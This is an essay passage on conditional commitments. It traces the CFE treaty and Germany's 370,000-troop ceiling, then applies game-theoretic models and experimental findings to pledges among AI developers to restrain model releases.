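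The limits on weapons had more effect. By November 1995 the parties had removed 47,424 major weapons systems, about 95% of what the treaty required. Germany had to get rid of more than any country except Russia, because it had inherited the East German army's equipment, and it finished in May, about six months early. It met its target partly by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies, which the treaty allowed. Belarus stopped destroying weapons in February 1995, saying it could not afford to continue. It resumed in October, after the German foreign minister had assured it of help and the first technical aid had arrived.

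The most serious breach concerned the flanks, the treaty's term for the northern and southern edges of the area it covers. Russia could keep only a fifth of its treaty-limited weapons in a flank zone that covered more than half of its European territory. When war broke out in Chechnya, in the south of that zone, Russia sent more equipment there than the treaty allowed, and it was still over the limit at the November 1995 deadline. The other parties agreed to call this a technical violation. In May 1996 they redrew the zone and raised the limit on Russian equipment in the original zone from 4,360 items to 8,716, with a slightly lower limit to follow in 1999.

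The parties loosened a limit in the CFE treaty rather than let the treaty fail over it. The breach did not affect the German ceiling. Genscher's statement had no clause that would have let Germany raise its numbers if another party broke the treaty, and Bonn had no use for one because the Bundeswehr was already below 370,000 and still shrinking.

### A second treaty that never took effect

The CFE treaty set limits for two groups of states, which in 1990 matched the two alliances. By the late 1990s this structure no longer made sense. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in March 1999, but the treaty still counted them in the eastern group. The parties therefore signed an adapted version in Istanbul on November 19, 1999. It replaced the two groups with ceilings for each country and allowed other European states to join.

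Like the original, the adapted treaty would enter into force only when every signatory had ratified it. This time the condition was never met, because no NATO state ratified the treaty. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did.

The NATO states added a condition that was not in the adapted treaty's rule on entry into force. They decided not to ratify the treaty until Russia had kept other promises it had made at Istanbul. Russia had promised to remove its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and all its troops by the end of 2002, and had made similar commitments about its bases in Georgia. These were political promises in separate documents.

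Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* describes how NATO's demands also changed. In May 2000 the alliance's main concern was the number of Russian weapons in the North Caucasus, where a second war in Chechnya had begun. At the end of 2001 Russia announced that it was back within the adapted treaty's limits there, with 1,294 tanks against a permitted 1,300. Other states wanted to verify this, but nobody could guarantee the safety of inspectors in a war zone. By its Prague summit in November 2002, NATO no longer mentioned Chechnya among its demands, and those that remained concerned Georgia and Moldova. The Russian foreign ministry complained that its partners turned to a new pretext whenever an old one stopped working, and that the agreements with Georgia and Moldova "have no bearing on the CFE Treaty".

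The Russians had a point about the procedure, since a party that meets one demand and then faces another will eventually conclude that no amount of compliance is enough. But the link was less arbitrary than they claimed. The adapted treaty says that a state may keep treaty-limited weapons in another country only with that country's consent or under a UN resolution, and Georgia and Moldova were complaining about foreign troops on their territory without their consent. Dunay thinks Chechnya was no longer a good enough reason to withhold ratification. He also accuses Russia of violating the adapted treaty's rule on consent by keeping forces in Moldova.

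A condition can work badly when it depends on someone outside the bargain, as it did in Moldova. Russia removed or destroyed its treaty-limited weapons there by November 2001, ahead of schedule. But about 2,500 soldiers stayed in Transdniestria, a separatist-controlled strip of Moldova, where they guarded some 42,000 tons of old ammunition. The separatist leaders opposed its removal and demanded concessions in return for allowing it. By December 2002 only six trainloads had left, and Dunay calculated that at this rate the withdrawal might take decades.

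The NATO states would ratify the arms treaty if Russia withdrew its troops, but Russia had made withdrawal conditional on a political settlement of Transdniestria's status. The separatists profited from the unsettled situation and had little reason to allow a settlement. Although they had signed nothing, they could block a treaty among 30 states by refusing to settle.

Another difference was that in 1992, states that failed to ratify would have been left without any treaty, whereas in 1999 the parties had agreed that the original CFE treaty would stay in force until the new one replaced it. The NATO states could therefore wait and still receive Russian data, carry out inspections and hold Russia to the old rules. The delay mainly hurt Russia, because new members could accede only once the adapted treaty was in force, and so Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 with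 no CFE limits on their territory. A condition that needs every party's consent is much less likely to be met when some of the parties are comfortable without it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had the same problem for longer. It opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until it has been ratified by 44 named states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The drafters wanted nobody to be bound while a country able to build a bomb stayed out. India announced before the signing that it would not join, and its refusal alone was enough to block the treaty. North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

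Most of these states have still refrained from testing. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion. Restraint can thus last a long time even when the condition for making it binding has not been met, at least when states see little to gain from abandoning it. But it depends on each government continuing to choose it, and the treaty's on-site inspections are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

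### The CFE treaty collapses

In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would stop carrying out the original CFE treaty, and the suspension took effect that December. Among other things, Russia demanded that the NATO states ratify the adapted version, but the suspension gave them one more reason not to. In 2011 the NATO states stopped carrying out the treaty toward Russia, and in March 2015 Russia announced that it was ending its participation completely.

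Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, traces how the treaty lost its value for Moscow. The treaty did not stop NATO from admitting new members near Russia's borders. Russia also objected to the NATO states' refusal to ratify the adapted treaty and to American plans for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. But Wilcox attributes the final break to Russia's wish to dominate its neighbors, increasingly by using its army. If that is right, ratifying the adapted treaty might have delayed Russia's departure but would probably not have prevented it.

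Russia formally withdrew from the CFE Treaty on November 7, 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. According to *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) by the Auswärtiges Amt, the German foreign ministry, the German government decided the same day to suspend the treaty, after consulting its NATO allies, and the suspension took legal effect on April 8, 2024. Other NATO states also suspended the treaty rather than withdraw, which leaves them able to resume it. The ministry has said that the parties could apply it again if Russia fundamentally changed its behavior.

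### Whether the ceiling still binds

Germany's troop cuts started when a treaty entered into force in 1992. Nothing can undo that event, but Germany has not applied the treaty since April 2024. Does the ceiling of 370,000 troops still apply?

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give the fullest public answer, in the February 2025 paper that also examined the pledge's legal force. They think the ceiling has probably lapsed. If the pledge was only political, it never created a legal duty. If it was legally binding, they see strong reasons to conclude that it stopped binding when Germany suspended the CFE treaty, if not earlier.

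They reach this conclusion in two steps. First, Germany repeated its pledge in a declaration attached to the CFE treaty, and suspending a treaty normally suspends the documents attached to it. Second, although nobody has suspended Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty, they argue that it has no content of its own on troop numbers. It only refers to the pledge made in the CFE talks, so any duty under it is suspended along with the CFE treaty. They also cite the condition itself. The cuts were to begin when the CFE treaty entered into force, so the pledge would probably have become obsolete if there had been no treaty in 1990. On their reading, the duty would revive if Germany ended its suspension of the CFE treaty.

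The argument's weak point is its treatment of the condition. Genscher did not say the ceiling would last only as long as the treaty did, and Zoellick, the only negotiator the paper quotes on this question, thought the commitment did not depend on the treaty at all. If that was right in 1990, it is hard to see why the pledge should end with the treaty in 2024. Germany also repeated the pledge in the Two Plus Four Treaty, which was meant to be final. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026), a legal briefing for members of parliament, points out that this treaty has no exit clause and that no party can end it alone.

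Other legal writing is divided. *Völkerrechtliche Verpflichtungen aus dem Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) lists the duties Germany still has under the treaty. It names the renunciation of nuclear weapons and the ban on foreign troops in the former East Germany, but not the troop ceiling. A leading commentary on the German constitution treats Article 3 as a limit on the peacetime size of the armed forces. The edition cited dates from August 2024, four months after the suspension, but the passage may predate it, since publishers of such works do not revise every passage for each edition.

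The disagreement arose because the drafting left unclear whether the condition had to be met only once or whether Germany's promise holds only while the others remain bound. Genscher's sentence reads as if meeting the condition once was enough, but the parliamentary lawyers treat the CFE treaty as a continuing requirement. In 1990 nobody needed to choose between these readings, because nobody was planning for the treaty's collapse. The difference would matter much sooner for AI developers. If a company agrees to hold back a model once its rivals have accepted the same limit, everyone will want to know whether it is still bound when one of them pulls out.

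The question has no practical consequences in Germany for now, because the Bundeswehr has only about half the soldiers the 1990 pledge allows. It had 185,000 to 186,000 in April 2026, according to figures from Defense Minister Boris Pistorius that the Russian state news agency TASS reported.

The government wants this number to grow. Reuters' *Germany unveils military strategy but sticks to troop target* (2026) reports that in April 2026 it published a military strategy with a target of 260,000 active troops, and resisted demands from senior officers for a larger increase. About 200,000 reservists would bring the total to 460,000. A classified mobilization plan that Germany's top general presented to a parliamentary committee in June uses the same figures. The plan is built around 2029, the year by which German planners think Russia may be able to attack NATO territory, but recruitment is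 to continue into the mid-2030s, according to the defense news site Großwald.

A total of 460,000 would breach the ceiling only if reservists count. The government said in 1991 that the pledge covered active personnel, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages agree. They point out that Germany never behaved as if reservists counted. In the 1990s it planned to be able to mobilize 680,000 soldiers in a war, and in 2000 the cabinet approved a structure with a wartime strength of 500,000. Reservists on active duty are part of the armed forces, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude that the pledge limits peacetime strength and lets Germany exceed 370,000 temporarily to defend itself.

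On this reading, Germany could meet its target and still have room for another 110,000 active soldiers. Pistorius has said that 460,000 "is not a limit" and that Germany may go higher if the situation gets worse. He hasn't ruled out a return to compulsory service, which Germany suspended in 2011. Even so, the government has announced no plan that would require it to decide whether the ceiling is still binding.

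Russian officials do accuse Germany of breaking the 1990 settlement, but on broader grounds than the troop ceiling. Telyashev's *Небензя обвинил Берлин в нарушении договора о воссоединении Германии* reports that in June 2026 Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, told Russian state television that Germany was remilitarizing and that its policy was the direct opposite of what the Two Plus Four Treaty intended. Nebenzya relied on the idea that no threat to peace would ever again come from Germany, and did not mention the ceiling of 370,000. That figure would not have helped his case, since Germany would have to double its active forces to reach it.

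## How "I will if you will" changes a rival's choice

Germany's promise never had to hold back a government that was eager to go ahead. A small game with invented payoffs can show what a conditional promise does in that harder case. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model ready and must either hold it back (restrain) or release it (race). Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

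| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both restraining, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

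A has two separate motives for racing. It fears getting 0 if it holds back alone, and it is tempted by the 4 it could get by racing while B holds back. Removing the fear may not reduce the temptation.

An unconditional promise helps with neither. If A commits to restraint, B still races because it prefers a payoff of 4 to 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on artificial agents that bargain, states more generally that no one-sided commitment of this kind leads both players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

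### Adding a pledge

Each developer could also have a third option, a pledge to restrain itself if the other has made the same pledge or is restraining itself anyway. We assume for now that somebody can enforce the pledge.

| | B restrains | B races | B pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A pledges** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

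If both pledge, each pledge triggers the other and both developers restrain. If A pledges and B races, A's pledge never takes effect, so A races too and gets 1. A developer that pledges therefore never gets 0. For A, pledging is better than restraining outright if B races, and at least as good otherwise.

The pledge also changes B's choice. B can get 4 by racing against a developer that simply restrains, but only 1 by racing against one that has pledged, because racing keeps the pledge from taking effect. Pledging or restraining would get B 3 instead. When both have pledged, neither can gain by switching to another option, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

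Both developers racing is also an equilibrium. A developer that is certain its rival will race gets 1 whether or not it pledges, so it has no incentive to pledge. The pledge therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Only one side needs to make a conditional promise, as long as the promise is binding and the other side knows about it before choosing. If A has pledged, B gets 3 by restraining and 1 by racing. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) notes that Howard's 1971 book on the prisoner's dilemma studied this one-sided form. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in 1956 that a bargainer should commit to a conditional choice.

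### Fear and temptation

If nobody enforces the pledges, however, either developer can still release its model without consequences after both have pledged and the trigger has occurred. The payoffs are then the same as in the first table. Each developer gets 4 rather than 3 by breaking its word while the other keeps it, and each knows that the other faces the same temptation, so each again fears that the other will release. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge that does not bind after the trigger has no effect.

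With these numbers, a developer gains 1 by breaking its pledge, whether the other keeps its pledge (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). An expected penalty of more than 1 would remove this incentive. The actual penalty would have to exceed 2 if outsiders noticed only half of all violations, and 10 if they noticed one in ten.

The result is different if racing alone is less attractive. A company that released its model alone might face lawsuits, or its managers might worry about an accident. Either could lower the lone racer's payoff, say from 4 to 2, and leave the other payoffs unchanged.

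| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to restrain if B does, but still prefers to race if B races, which makes this an assurance game. Without a pledge, A's fear that B will race can be enough to make both companies race. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraining is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraining is better only if *p* is above one half. A developer that puts the chance at 40% will race, because it expects 1.4 from racing and 1.2 from restraining, even though both companies would prefer joint restraint.

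In this game, the trigger makes A's pledge work without any penalty for breaking it. If B races, the pledge doesn't bind A, so A can race too. If B restrains, A has no reason to break the pledge. Whatever B does, pledging is now at least as good for A as racing or restraining outright.

Even here, the trigger has to give A reliable information about B. A developer that secretly intended to race might also sign a pledge, since it would get 2 instead of 1 if its rival restrained itself. B's signature therefore reassures A only if A already believes that B has the payoffs of the assurance game, or can see that B is holding its model back.

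Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs follow the pattern of the first table. He adds that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis also analyzed arms races as a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI companies, so we don't know which game they face. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game but B would get 4 by racing alone, B would break an unenforced pledge. A would expect this and race too. Both developers therefore need enforcement even if only one is tempted to race alone.

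In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested remedies for fear and temptation separately. They asked people in a laboratory to contribute money to a group effort that would fail if too few did so. A money-back guarantee refunded contributors if the effort failed, which removed the fear of paying for nothing. A "fair share" rule required everyone to contribute if the effort succeeded, which removed the temptation to let others pay. In three replications, the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly, but the money-back guarantee did no better than having neither rule.

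The researchers had expected this because people who believe a money-back guarantee will persuade others to contribute have more reason to keep their own money. The subjects' stated expectations of others gave this explanation some support, though the researchers thought it did not account for everything. Playing for small sums in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to release a frontier model, but the result is a reason to doubt that a pledge will work just because it is safe to make.

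### Does either promise ever start?

The tables assume that two pledges trigger each other, but they may not. If A promises to start restraining itself when B starts, and B promises the same, each could wait forever for the other without breaking its promise.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes how conditional commitments can fail to determine what the players do. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to matching what the other does, they can keep their commitments either by both cooperating or by both defecting. Other pairs of commitments cannot both be kept. Suppose two shops each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

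Making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, rather than on its action, avoids this problem. Developer A should promise to restrain itself if developer B *has signed the same kind of pledge*. Anyone can check whether B has signed before either developer restrains itself, so the two promises are not circular.

In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other spouse's lawyer becomes aggressive too. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.

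That is not quite true of the pledge in the second table. If B restrains unconditionally, A would get 4 by racing but only 3 by pledging, because A's pledge also covers a rival that restrains without signing. A flexible lawyer would take advantage of such an opponent. If the pledge were drafted in the same way, to protect only those who sign, every developer would have a reason to sign. But a company that held back its model without signing could then get the worst result in the table, 0. Anyone who wants to encourage early, voluntary restraint might reasonably prefer the more generous wording.

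Ordinary contracts already make one signature depend on another. Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office full of different contracts, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They don't have to sign at the same moment, since one signature has no effect without the other. But they do have to talk beforehand, because if they sign different contracts, they have no agreement, even if both contracts are sensible.

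With more parties, someone can count the pledges, as the Netherlands did with the ratifications of the CFE treaty. States could ratify before scrapping any tanks, so none had to wait for the others to disarm.

Counting takes more care when the parties promise different things. In Heitzig's climate example in *Learning to Cooperate via Conditional Commitments*, the European Union offers a 20% cut if the United States makes a 10% cut, and the United States offers 10% if the European Union makes 20%. The cuts become binding only when both offers have been made. A counter could handle a longer list by assuming that every promise has taken effect, striking out any whose condition fails, and rechecking the rest until none fail. If every condition only requires others to do at least a certain amount, this method finds the most restraint that the promises allow. The parties would have to agree on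 this procedure in advance, because a counter who started by assuming that nobody had acted might conclude that nobody has to.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs allow an even more direct solution. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

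With the payoffs in the first table, two copies of this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The programs do not have to predict each other's behavior, because they can compare their texts without running them. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and note that earlier writers had proposed it.

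Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Each player submits the same program, which carries out an agreed plan if all the submitted texts match. If one player's text differs, the other players' programs keep that player's payoff as low as they can. This can sustain any plan that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. In the first table that minimum is 1, so both joint restraint and a race can be sustained.

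Kalai and colleagues prove a broader version for two players, in which each can also decline to commit. Their commitments let the players choose their actions by a joint lottery that neither controls. In one of their games, two players who randomize separately can get at most 3.125 each, while a shared lottery gives them 5 each on average. Developers could use a lottery if, for example, only one of two models could safely be released first.

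These theorems show what is possible, but cooperation based on exact copying is fragile, because one extra space in a program's text would make the programs defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though the reasoning again seems circular because each is looking for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate.

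No general method can work out what every possible program will do, so proofs are not always available. Lin and colleagues instead had language models read an opponent's code and revise their own side's code in response. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a small simulated world where agents gather food. It would be harder with companies. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that such schemes require the players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A developer that reads a rival's signed policy still cannot tell what the people who will apply it intend. The idea that carries over best is to have every developer sign the same text, with each obligation depending on the other signatures.

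### Five developers and a threshold

With more than two parties, a pledge also has to specify how many others must join. Suppose there are five developers. Each one that restrains itself gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every developer, including itself. If *k* developers restrain themselves, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 and each of the others gets 2*k*.

| Developers restraining | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each of the others | Total |
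|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |

A developer always loses 3 by restraining, because it gives up 5 and gets back only 2 of the benefit it creates. So without an agreement, none of the five developers restrains, even though they would all be better off if they all did.

Suppose the pledges bind only once three developers have made them. If exactly three pledge, each of them gets 1. If one withdrew, the pledges would no longer bind and it would get 0, so all three stay. The two outsiders get 6 each. If one joined, it would get 3 as the fourth member, so both stay out. The agreement is therefore stable with three members and two free-riders, developers that benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves.

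There are ten possible groups of three, and every developer would rather be outside the group than in it. Each might therefore wait, hoping that three others will join. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied this problem in experiments where people could opt out of such groups. They were more likely to rush to opt out when free-riding paid more.

Raising the threshold to five removes the free-riders. If the other four have pledged, a developer gets 5 by pledging and 0 by refusing, because nobody restrains if it refuses. If any of the others refuses, the developer gets 0 whether or not it pledges. No developer can lose by pledging, but any one of them can block the agreement. Suppose one developer gives up 12 by restraining, instead of 5. It would get −2 by joining, so it refuses, and all five get 0. With a threshold of four, the other four could have gone ahead and received 3 each, though the fifth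 would have received 8 without restraining.

### What treaties and experiments suggest

Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015). The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the harmful substances.

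*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) examines why governments that would like to free-ride accept such rules, using a model in which countries choose the threshold themselves. They may accept the rules partly because they choose the threshold before they know who will be left outside. If each of the five developers had an equal chance of being among the members, a threshold of three would be worth 3 to it on average, a threshold of four would be worth 4, and a threshold of five would be worth 5, so all of them would vote for five. A developer that already expected to be left outside would vote differently.

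In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund had 72 people in groups of six vote on a membership threshold and then decide whether to join an agreement. They played 20 rounds. Agreements formed in 85% of rounds when the group did best if all six contributed, but in only 47.5% when contributions beyond the third added nothing.

Much of the difference came from people who refused deals that would have earned them more than no agreement. In one version, each of three members would have earned 13.5 and each outsider 23.5, while everyone got 10 if the agreement failed. Across the versions where three members were enough, groups adopted a threshold of three in 59 rounds, and the agreement failed in 31. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. The paper attributes this to a dislike of unequal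 outcomes. The problem could be worse for competing companies, because a rival that gains more from an agreement can use the advantage to take customers.

A party can also free-ride inside an agreement, by joining to help meet the threshold and then breaking its word while the others keep theirs. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, studied this with 160 people in groups of ten, using the same kind of payoffs as the five-developer example. In the simplest version, a contribution cost 7 and gave everyone 3, so three was the smallest group whose members would come out ahead.

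Two other versions let members break their promises and charged them for an inspector, which raised the cost of membership to about 15. At that cost, a group needed at least six members to be worthwhile. A fourth version charged the same total but carried out all promises automatically, so the researchers could separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the higher cost and minimum group size.

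| Members needed | Could members break their promise? | Agreements formed | Promises kept | Average contributors per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | No | 96.2% | All | 4.10 |
| 6 of 10 | No | 61.5% | All | 3.81 |
| 6 of 10 | Yes | 53.8% | 68.4% | 2.46 |
| 10 of 10 | Yes | 88.5% | 71.3% | 6.31 |

The averages include rounds in which no agreement formed. Requiring everyone to join worked best by a wide margin, even though one person could block the agreement. The researchers suggest that people joined more readily because nobody could profit by staying out. But a group of AI developers, unlike a group of ten students, might include a member with a strong special reason to refuse.

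The rate of cheating is more worrying. Nearly a third of members broke their promises, although doing so saved only 4 and carried an expected penalty of 4.8 (an 80% chance that the inspector would catch them and fine them 6). People who cared only about their earnings therefore had reason to comply. The researchers call the cheating a puzzle and recommend stricter enforcement than the theory requires. For a pledge between developers, a penalty only slightly larger than the gain from an early release would probably be too small.

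Other experiments study people who contribute on the condition that others do. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) argue that many people will contribute to a common good but do not want to give much more than the average. After each round, those who gave more than the others cut back while the rest give the same amount, so the average keeps falling until contributions reach zero. A developer that promised only to be "as careful as its competitors" could start the same decline. A fixed common limit avoids this problem because a party either meets it or breaks it.

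Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared ways of negotiating such commitments. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* describes their design. Groups of four people with unequal stakes negotiated a binding contract over a computer network, in neutral language that never mentioned the climate. Some groups negotiated individual contributions, as in the Paris Agreement, some a complex common commitment, as in the Kyoto Protocol, and others a uniform minimum contribution. The uniform minimum was substantially more effective than the other two. One likely reason is that under a uniform rule, anyone who asks the others for more must also offer more. By contrast, each government chose its own troop ceiling in 1992.

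Negotiators disagree on where to set a threshold. Kesternich surveyed delegates to the climate talks for *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016). Small countries with little bargaining power preferred a large number of members, while industrialized countries favored a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted the emissions threshold low enough that a treaty could take effect without their signature.

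## How dangerous and how visible a race must be for restraint to last

The tables in the last section gave each developer a single choice, so no developer could respond when another broke its pledge. Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time, and they respond to each other. The danger also changes, because it depends on how far the technology is ahead of the means of controlling it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both features and ask when two firms that care only about their own profits would hold back without a government forcing them to.

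### A race against the safety level

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety, which stands for alignment research and how well institutions have prepared, also advances, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and it would end both firms' profits for good. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 59%. A pause removes the danger only once safety catches up with the model's capability. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that both firms advance along the safety level at speed *g*, which carries no risk.

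A firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns profit at the rate e^(α*x* − β*y*). α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a firm values future profits than present ones.

One formula gives most of the values below. If a firm's profit starts at 1 and grows at rate *m*, and the firm discounts the future at rate *r* and faces a constant hazard *h*, its expected total profit is 1/(*r* − *m* + *h*). Because the hazard may rise as the firms get further above the safety level, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the safety level worth the same to the firms.

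### Three levels of danger

Slowing from full speed to speed *g* costs a firm (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm recovers (1 − *g*)β, so slowing together costs each firm only (1 − *g*)(α − β). The costs of slowing alone and of slowing together are the two cutoffs in the main result. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, so the cutoffs are 1.0 for slowing alone and 0.5 for slowing together.

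| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

Below the lower cutoff, the lost growth outweighs the danger even when both firms slow down. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead of a racing rival gains by slowing to the speed of safety for a while, because it values escaping the danger more than the growth it gives up. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

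The middle range is the most interesting for conditional promises. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and two firms that start level with each other and with safety, the formula gives these values if each firm picks a speed and never changes it.

| What the firms do | Growth of own profit | Hazard | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.345 |
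| It paces, its rival races | 0 | 0.9 | 0.256 |
| It races, its rival paces | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.417 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma from the last section with different numbers. A hazard above 1.0 would push the last value below 0.400 and make this an assurance game. At a hazard below 0.5, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so they face no dilemma, though people outside the firms might still prefer pacing.

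A firm that slows down alone from a level start falls behind without becoming any safer, because its rival's model now creates the danger for both. A firm with a small lead gains a short period of safety by slowing down, but not enough to make up for losing its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is at the safety level and 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces for 0.2 time units, until the rival catches up, and then both race, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

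### What a promise can change

In the one-shot tables, a pledge that nobody enforced had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Here, a promise to pace as long as the other firm paces, and to race if it doesn't, can hold without any outside penalty. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that keeps the promise gets 0.400, while one that breaks it gets 0.345 because its rival starts racing at once. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

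This works only if the promise stays conditional after it has taken effect. If a developer's promise became permanent once the trigger was met and its rival then broke away, the developer would get 0.256 and the rival 0.417. Genscher's wording left open whether his promise stayed conditional, which did no practical harm, but for firms in this middle range the arrangement would depend on it.

Racing is just as stable as pacing in this range, and neither firm can switch between them alone. A conditional promise would let them switch together, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not exchange promises. The model therefore shows that joint restraint could last, but not how two racing firms would reach it.

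Some developers say they would prefer a joint pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about this in Davos in January 2026: would he call for a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would stop as well? He answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit both the middle range and the top one. Someone who expected the pause never to happen could also easily give them.

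At a hazard of 0.4, the promise fails even with perfect visibility, because each firm gets 0.417 if both race and still only 0.400 if both pace. A firm can secure at least 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat from the rival can deter it. An outsider would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing could last at the same hazard of 0.4. The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

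### Late starts and large leads

All these values assume that the firms slow down before they pass the safety level. Firms already above it have to wait without growing while the danger remains. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms would rather keep racing than wait once they are about 0.06 capability units above the safety level. A joint race that starts at the safety level passes that point after 0.12 time units. The exact figure means little outside the example, but a promise with a slow trigger could take effect after both sides have lost their reason to keep it.

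A large lead can also prevent pacing. The strategy that sustains pacing requires the leader to wait while the firm behind races to catch up. With the same numbers, a leader at the safety level will wait only if its lead is less than about 0.29. At that point it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. A common ceiling on capability would let the weaker firm catch up, but a promise by everyone to stop where they are would not.

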